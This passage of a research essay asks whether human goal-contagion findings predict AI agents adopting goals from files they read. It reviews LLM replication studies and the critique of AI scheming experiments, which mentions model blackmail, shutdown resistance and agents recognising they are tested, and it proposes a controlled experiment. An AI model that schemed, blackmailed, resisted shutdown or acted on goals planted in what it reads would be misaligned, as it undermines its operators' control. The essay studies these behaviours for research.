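| Disgust affects judgements of intention (q) | 0.70 | −0.02 | −0.58 |
| Question order changes how closely two ratings of satisfaction agree (q) | 0.48 | −0.07 | 0.06 |

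The orderly-nature effect is the closest to goal priming. Participants read a passage that described a natural event as either structured or random, then reported how willing they were to pursue a goal of their own. The effect disappeared in Many Labs 2 and was also absent in GPT-3.5, where the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.19. But GPT-3.5 showed a huge effect in the custody study, which had failed to replicate in people, and strongly reversed the effect of tempting fate, which had replicated. The match on orderly nature is therefore not enough to show that the model tracks what is true of people.

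By Park and colleagues' criteria, GPT-3.5 matched three of the eight original results and three of the eight Many Labs 2 results. In one of the Many Labs 2 mismatches, the effect of the word "consumers" was almost the same size in GPT-3.5 as in people, but it was significant only in the much larger human sample. Even if we count that as a match, the model agreed with only half of the Many Labs 2 results, which are the better evidence about people. Eight studies of a model from 2022 are too few to establish how often models match human results, but they count against the idea that models reliably reproduce either the published effects or the true ones.

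The six studies that Park and colleagues couldn't analyse show another difference from people. GPT-3.5 gave practically the same answer every time, as if questions of taste or opinion had one correct answer. Its answer to a question about its politics was strongly conservative in 1,026 of 1,030 runs, but strongly liberal in 1,023 runs when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Repeating a prompt 1,000 times may therefore produce little more than random variation in wording, without the differences in history and temperament found among 1,000 people. The lack of variation also explains how the effect of the scarf could reach 9.25, since dividing a modest difference by a very small standard deviation produces an enormous d.

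In *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, Wong and Maier tried to restore some of the missing variety by giving models personas with different demographic details and personality traits. Their pilot results, reported in a conference abstract, also use studies from Many Labs 2. With personas, the models agreed with Many Labs 2 on 55.6% of the effects that replicated and 14.3% of those that didn't. Without personas, the figures were 16.7% and 0%. The percentages fit very small counts, such as five of nine and one of seven. Models apparently do worse on the effects that failed to replicate in people, but Wong and Maier don't report whether the models showed the original effect in those cases or something else.

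The results of Cui and colleagues support the same conclusion with far more data. Where the human study had found no significant effect, the models produced a significant one in 68% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, with as many responses as the original study had participants. Some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect that the models' more uniform answers revealed, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the cases. A model seems likely to react to almost any difference between two scenarios, whether or not people do.

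The models showed a significant effect about as often when people had not shown one as when they had, which weakens the apparent success in reproducing known effects. The human results did predict the direction of the effects, since the 73% to 81% includes only effects that went the same way as in people. Knowing that people respond to a scenario may therefore help to forecast the direction of a model's response, but not whether the model will respond at all.

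#### Whether the models have read the experiments

If a model's training data describe an experiment, its responses may reflect what participants reportedly did. Cui and colleagues considered this unlikely in their study because training data typically leave out the full text of subscription journals, GPT-4 couldn't accurately describe the articles, and each run included only one condition. These are fair points for recent management articles, but they are less reassuring for the farm story or the achievement words, which textbooks, blogs and hundreds of freely available papers describe. Failed replications are public too. Many Labs 2 published its results in 2018, so even GPT-3.5's null result for orderly nature could reflect its training data.

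*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) directly tested how a model's familiarity with an experiment influences its responses. Each experiment had a textbook version and a version with the same structure but invented content. The prompt named the experiment in half the trials and described an ordinary task in the other half. Most of the results come from one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B.

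In a version of Asch's line experiment, gpt-oss-120B never went along with the wrong majority when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When it was told that this was a replication of Asch, it conformed in 83% of trials, often stating the right answer first and then overriding it. When strings of invented symbols replaced the lines, it still conformed in 39% of trials if the experiment was named. Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the experiment was named.

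The obvious interpretation is that gpt-oss-120B imitated Asch's participants, drawing on descriptions of their behavior in its training data. But the phrase "conformity experiment" may also have worked as an instruction to conform. Bose acknowledges this and hasn't yet tested what happens when the prompt gives the experiment the wrong name.

Information about an effect isn't enough to make a model show it, however. People are more likely to continue a failing project if they have already invested in it (the sunk cost effect). This effect is at least as famous as goal priming, but gpt-oss-120B showed practically none of it under any condition, even when the prompt named it. Bose's baseline for people is a difference of about 35 percentage points.

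Bose also tested anchoring, in which people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. The number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers about ordinary facts, but when asked about invented quantities, the model gave roughly the number it had seen. People move about halfway towards the number on average. Using the only number available is arguably sensible for an invented quantity, so the model may have no bias in either case. Its average shift across both kinds of question could still look human.

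The farm experiment would have the same ambiguities if it were run on an agent. An agent that hurries towards the paid task after reading about Johan may recognise the study and act as it expects a participant to, while one that doesn't hurry may have read that the effect failed to replicate.

### What a changed belief about people should do to a forecast

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability that an agent adopts goals it encounters is 0.6 if goal contagion is real in people and 0.4 if it isn't. The gap between the two numbers represents the strength of the analogy and limits how much the human evidence can matter.

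If the analogy between people and models were perfect, these probabilities would be 1 for a real human effect and 0 for a false one. Experiments on models suggest putting them closer together. Sunk cost is well documented in people but was absent from gpt-oss-120B, so a real human effect shouldn't take the forecast near 1. Nor should a false one take it near 0, because the custody effect failed to replicate in people but was enormous in GPT-3.5.

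Someone who read the original papers in 2004 might have been 90% confident that goal contagion was real. The forecast for agents would then have been:

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

After reading the replications, the same person might lower that confidence to 20%:

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44

A drop of 70 percentage points in the belief about people lowers the forecast for agents by only 14 points, because the change in the forecast equals the change in belief multiplied by the gap between the two conditional probabilities (0.7 × 0.2). With a much stronger analogy, where those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the same drop would lower the forecast from 0.82 to 0.26. People who disagree about whether the human evidence is important therefore mostly disagree about the size of the gap.

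Cui and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on the value of 0.2. Their models reproduced between 73% and 81% of significant human effects, and showed a significant effect in 68% to 83% of the cases where people hadn't. The gap between the two rates is therefore at most 13 percentage points, and it could be negative. On those figures, the forecast would move by less than 10 points. The check is rough because a significant result isn't the same as a real effect, and because answering questions about a scenario differs from adopting a goal. Still, nothing in the data suggests that 0.2 is too small.

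Goal contagion in people is therefore a poor reason for alarm about agents. Even the confident reader of 2004 gets a forecast only 18 points higher than someone who is certain that the effect doesn't exist. The trading experiments by Menon and colleagues are better evidence for a warning about agents than the farm story is.

The failure of the human finding is also a poor reason to feel reassured about agents. In the example, the forecast is still 0.44, because most of it rests on facts about agents, such as their training to act on written requests. If an agent that manages money or runs code had anything like a 44% chance of adopting whatever goals it read about, its operator would have good reason to worry.

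By comparison, a single sound test on the agent itself would change the forecast a great deal and largely outweigh the disagreement about people. Suppose an experiment would detect goal adoption 80% of the time when it exists and mistakenly report it 5% of the time when it doesn't. Starting from 0.44, a positive result would raise the probability to about 0.93, and a negative one would lower it to about 0.14. Starting from 0.58, the results would be about 0.96 and 0.23.

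### The comparison at each link

The calculation treats goal adoption as one event with one probability, but the claimed chain has five links. A comparison with people is more useful for some links than for others.

| Link | Evidence in people | Evidence in agents | Whether the comparison helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | People read the word or story, though they may forget it | The text enters the context and usually stays there | Hardly, since researchers can inspect the context |
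| Goal inference | Good when the story is clear and someone asks; doubtful when nobody does | Probes can find an assigned goal; few tests of unstated ones | Yes, for predicting which details make a goal easy to infer |
| Activation | Related words come to mind faster, which doesn't show whose goal it is | Probes show that information is present, not that the model uses it | Only as a warning about indirect measures |
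| Goal adoption | No overall effect in the larger preregistered experiments | Some models continued another's drifted run; copying could explain much of it | Very little, because the causes differ |
| Behaviour | Independent repeats of social priming average about zero; copying and conformity are reliable | Varies greatly with the model, the prompt and the situation | Yes, for suggesting simpler explanations to rule out |

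Findings about goal inference have the strongest case for applying to AI agents, because models learn from human writing. Working out that Johan wants money depends on knowing why people usually take farm jobs, and that knowledge is common in the text models learn from. The same details should therefore often affect the answers of both people and models. Removing the holiday from the story in Graz made many more people name money as the goal, and it is reasonable to expect a model's answers to shift in the same direction. The findings on small changes of wording are still a reason to check whether they do.

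A model can learn what a goal is from what people write about it, but whether an agent adopts that goal depends on how developers trained it to treat text that isn't an instruction, which experiments on students can't tell us. The human theory also describes adoption as a distinct event, while an agent may end up with a mix of goals. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* sorted the goals that agents stated at the end of a run and needed a category for hybrids, such as a portfolio balanced between profit and low emissions.

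For interpreting an AI agent's behaviour, the most useful part of the human research is its mistakes. Psychologists spent years treating faster clicking or a better score as a sign of a new goal, and it would be easy to make the same mistake about the useless key in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

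## How to test whether agents adopt goals they encounter

Experiments on people are weak evidence about agents, so researchers need to test agents directly. When they do, they could easily repeat psychology's mistakes. Some striking effects reported in language models have already shrunk or vanished when other researchers checked them.

### Prompting effects that did not hold up

Between 2022 and 2024, several teams reported that small additions to a prompt make models answer more accurately. Kojima and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" and reported an average improvement of about 36%. Other teams told the model it was an expert, repeated the question, or added an emotional appeal such as "This is very important to my career". Another team reported that models give worse answers to users who seem uneducated.

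*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) retested these five effects on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, using 750 hand-checked questions. Four of the five changed average accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. The fifth, repeating the question, significantly helped the two Llama 3 models but none of the others. The step-by-step instruction significantly lowered one model's score on one test, by 11 points, but chance alone would produce one or two significant results across the 30 combinations of model and test.

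Selective reporting had inflated at least one of the original claims. The study of emotional appeals reported a relative improvement of 115%, but Vaugrante and colleagues point out that this was the result for the best of eleven appeals tested. The average improvement for all eleven was 4.4% on one set of tasks and 2.6% across all tasks.

These were conceptual replications, with different questions and mostly different models, so the original effects may have been real at the time. Newer models often reason step by step without being asked, which would make the instruction to do so redundant. The retest could also rule out large effects more reliably than small ones. Repeating the question had originally raised accuracy by only 2.7 points on average. If a model answers about 80% of questions correctly, a simple comparison on 750 questions has about a one in four chance of detecting a gain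 that small.

Later work supports the idea that these effects depend on the model. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models from three families on 218 programming tasks. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, and sometimes worsened its results, while Qwen2.5 still benefited substantially from worked examples. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested prompts for recognising psychological themes in text. Adding a persona, step-by-step reasoning or explanations never made a statistically significant difference over the plain prompt.

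Even rerunning a study with its own code can fail. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI models and had published materials that looked complete, but only five of these studies could be run. Two partly reproduced and three did not reproduce at all. One of the five had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of programs written in Python, but the reruns gave about 46% to 55%. The original paper hadn't stated which version of GPT-4 it used, so the model may have changed or the published figure may have been wrong.

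### The comparison with ape-language research

None of those studies was about goals. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), criticises research on goals, particularly experiments on AI scheming, which it defines as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". It compares these experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

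Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers collected such anecdotes without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who hoped to confirm the finding, recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. In his longest "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to beg repeatedly for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

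Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research also relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, and describes models as wanting or pretending things without enough evidence. Their objection to its theory is the most relevant to goal adoption. In many of the experiments, a model receives one goal, then encounters information that suggests another. If it pursues the second goal, the researchers may call this scheming, but the model may only be treating that information as an instruction. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment needs a condition in which they predict different behaviour.

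They also suggest testing the same kind of conflict in a harmless scenario. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two, which sounds alarming. But it might waver just as much if it were told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better. If so, the wavering would come from how models handle contradictory requests, not from a desire to survive.

Controls matter less when someone only wants to disprove a universal claim. A single clear case of blackmail, even in a contrived situation, refutes the claim that a model never blackmails anyone. But one agent buying recycled paper after reading a purchasing log doesn't show how often this happens or whether the agent adopted a goal.

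Other work on scheming addresses parts of the criticism. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that many experiments are unrealistic and lack hypotheses, but maintains that the results point to "genuinely concerning emerging AI behaviours". It also proposes monitoring incidents in real use. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests separately whether agents scheme of their own accord and whether they can scheme when given guidance, a distinction Summerfield and colleagues also ask researchers to draw.

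Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by explaining away every positive result on goal adoption as copying. Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, describes a similar "mimicry trap", in which people admit that a machine or animal has done something that would normally count as evidence of intelligence, then dismiss it as imitation. To prevent this, researchers should say before the experiment what copying would look like and which results it could not explain.

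### What is easier and harder than with people

Once a participant has read the farm story, no psychologist can find out what that person would have done without it. Researchers can give a model the same prompt twice and change only the file it reads, and the first run leaves no memory that could affect the second. Large samples are also cheap. Angermeir and colleagues repeated four of their five studies 30 times each, for roughly $30 to $40 per study. If the model's weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, rerun the experiment years later and examine the model's internal activity.

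Many of the most capable models are available only through a company's servers, and companies withdraw or update them. Of the 18 studies with materials that looked usable, at least four depended on models that OpenAI had already withdrawn. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) therefore uses its stored measurements rather than a rerun as the reference for checking its numbers. Researchers should save every transcript, because they can't go back to a hosted model to ask a question they forgot.

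Models can also be extremely sensitive to details that people would ignore. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character that separated worked examples in a prompt. In three small open-weight models, scores on a standard multiple-choice test varied by 18 to 29 points. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" between the examples and 33% with "?". A much larger Llama model was no more robust than a small one. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive, but researchers who compare only two files could still mistake an effect of formatting for an effect of a goal.

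An agent may recognise that it is being tested, much as a person may guess the purpose of a psychology experiment, and then do what it expects the researchers to want. Menon and colleagues found explicit signs of this recognition in some of their transcripts. Leaving out those runs can bias the comparison, because if agents recognise the test more often with one file than with another, the remaining runs are no longer comparable. Researchers should report the results with and without those runs.

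### An experiment on goal adoption

Suppose an agent orders supplies for an office. Its instructions are to buy products that meet a given specification and to spend as little as possible. To find the delivery address, it has to open a file, so it has a reason to read the file that has nothing to do with anyone's goal. The researchers randomly choose one of three versions:

- The goal file records purchases by an employee who paid extra for recycled paper and asked suppliers to take back their packaging. A reader can infer that the employee wanted to reduce waste, but the file doesn't name this goal or ask anyone to pursue it.
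- The neutral file has the same length and layout, but lists routine purchases that don't suggest any particular goal.
- The same-words file mentions recycled paper and packaging as often as the goal file, but only as entries in a product index, with no sign that anyone was trying to reduce waste.

The last version is there because a model might respond to the word "recycled" without representing anyone's goal. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues, about a different effect, that a model sensitive to surface features can appear to track something it does not represent.

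#### Measuring inference and adoption

To measure whether the agent inferred the goal, the researchers stop some runs after it has read the file and ask what the person behind the purchases was trying to achieve. These have to be separate runs, because the question could suggest the goal to an agent that still has purchases to make. People who don't know which file the agent read then judge the answers. The supermarket story in Graz, from which 84% of readers inferred the goal, is a reasonable standard for a clear file.

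In open-weight models, researchers can also use a probe to look for the goal in runs where nobody asks the agent about it. If the probe responds equally to the goal file and the same-words file, it has probably detected the vocabulary rather than the goal.

To show that it has adopted a goal, an agent must take an action that costs extra and serves only that goal. Later in the run, the agent has to order printer toner. A new cartridge costs £40. A refilled one with the same print quality, guarantee and delivery time costs £48, so the only reason to choose it is to reduce waste. Toner doesn't appear in any of the files, so the agent can't make this choice just by copying an earlier purchase. The evidence would be stronger if the first supplier ran out of refilled cartridges and the agent looked for another supplier, because an agent acting from habit would be less likely to do so. Only the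 first toner order counts, because the agent's own choice could influence its later ones.

The agent might also choose the refilled cartridge because it thinks its employer cares about waste. So in half the runs, a note explains that the file comes from an unrelated company and ended up in the folder by mistake. The purchases and the implied goal stay the same, but they are no longer evidence of what the employer wants. In separate runs, the researchers ask the agent what its employer wants. If reading the unrelated company's file changes the answer, the note has not worked.

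Telling the agent to ignore everything except price would be a worse test. That instruction might prevent the agent from acting on a misunderstanding, but it might also stop the agent from acting on a goal it had adopted.

Models may also already favour reducing waste because of their training. The experiment should therefore use many goals, including some with no moral appeal, such as buying everything from suppliers in one particular town. Each goal gets its own set of three files and its own choice in which pursuing the goal means giving something up. If only the appealing goals have an effect, the files may be activating preferences the model already had, much as Aarts and colleagues suggested their stories did in people.

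#### Delay, wording and the prediction

In some runs, the agent places twenty unrelated orders between reading the file and buying the toner. The file is still in the context, so an effect after this delay shows only that the intervening text did not eliminate the file's influence. In other runs, the software deletes the file from the context before the toner order. Any remaining effect must then come through something the agent wrote or did after reading the file. The researchers can inspect the record of what it wrote and did to see whether it noted an aim, an assumed company policy or neither.

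The researchers also write several versions of the agent's instructions and assign them at random, in the same proportions for every file. They test perhaps six models from at least three developers, including two models with public weights. They report each model separately because an average could hide that one model readily adopts goals and the other five never do.

The researchers preregister their main prediction, how they will classify runs, and which runs they will exclude. The prediction might be that when the files come from an unrelated company, the goal file increases costly choices by at least five percentage points compared with each control file. Preregistration matters even more here than in psychology, because a researcher can try dozens of prompts in an afternoon and report only the one that worked. Pilot tests can catch mistakes, but they should use different files from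 the main experiment.

### Why 1,000 runs can be worth only 93

If researchers write 20 goal files and run a model 50 times with each, they get 1,000 results, but these are not independent. One file might include a vivid sentence about landfill, which would affect all 50 of its runs. More runs with that file would estimate its effect more precisely, but would not show how a different file would work.

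The correlation between runs that share a document, written ρ (rho), measures how much this matters. A value of 0.2 means that about a fifth of the variation in results comes from differences between documents. If each result has variance σ², the sum of m runs with one document has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For independent runs, the variance would be σ²/m. The part in square brackets, which statisticians call the design effect, is how many times larger the variance becomes because the runs share a document. With 50 runs per document and a correlation of 0.2:

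1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2 = 10.8

1,000 / 10.8 ≈ 93

The 1,000 runs therefore estimate the average effect of such documents about as precisely as 93 independent runs would. If the agent makes the costly choice in 30% of runs, the 95% interval extends about 9 points on either side. Treating all 1,000 runs as independent would wrongly shrink that to about 3 points.

Treating runs as independent when they aren't can produce false effects. Suppose a researcher compares two unrelated groups of 20 documents, drawn from types that influence the agent equally on average. A test that assumes all the runs are independent is supposed to report a false difference 5% of the time, but with a design effect of 10.8, it would do so about 55% of the time.

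Writing more documents increases the effective number of runs far more than repeating the same documents does. With 500 runs per document, the 10,000 runs would be equivalent to about 99 independent ones, and more runs of the same documents could not raise this above 100. A hundred documents with ten runs each give only 1,000 runs, but the design effect falls to 2.8 and the effective number rises to about 357. The experiments by Menon and colleagues on takeover under pressure are the extreme case, because all the runs used a single record.

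These figures are for comparing unrelated groups of files. In the proposed experiment, each goal has its own three matching files, so anything that influences all three equally cancels out, and the comparison may be more precise. The size of the effect can still vary from goal to goal. A simple and safe analysis is to calculate one difference between the goal file and a control file for each goal, and to treat those differences as the sample. Twenty goals then give 20 differences per model, however many times the researchers run each model.

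### What each result would mean

The researchers can decide in advance how they will interpret each pattern of results.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Separate runs don't identify the goal after reading the goal file | The file was unclear, so the experiment hasn't tested adoption of an inferred goal |
| Runs identify the goal, but costly choices are about equally common after all three files | No detectable adoption, and possibly no effect if the estimate is precise enough |
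| Costly choices increase about equally after the goal file and the same-words file | A response to words or topics |
| The agent buys more recycled paper but not more refilled toner | Copying |
| Costly choices increase only when the file comes from the agent's own company | Following a presumed instruction |
| Costly choices increase after the goal file, compared with both controls, even when it comes from an unrelated company | Goal adoption, with stronger support if the agent also searches for another supplier |

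Here, "goal adoption" describes a pattern of behaviour and does not imply that the agent consciously wants anything. Results may be mixed. If a goal file from the agent's own company raises the share of choices that sacrifice something for the goal by 20 points, and the same file from another company raises it by 6, the agent's assumption that the file is an instruction probably explains most of the effect but not all of it.

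A nonsignificant result is not enough to show that there is no effect. Suppose the agent chooses the refilled cartridge in 10% of runs after both the goal file and a control file. With 20 documents and 50 runs each, the interval around the difference of zero would extend about 9 points either way, so the test could easily miss a real effect of 5 points. With 100 documents and 10 runs each, the interval would extend about 4 points either way, so the researchers could conclude that any average effect on that model was smaller than the one they had predicted.
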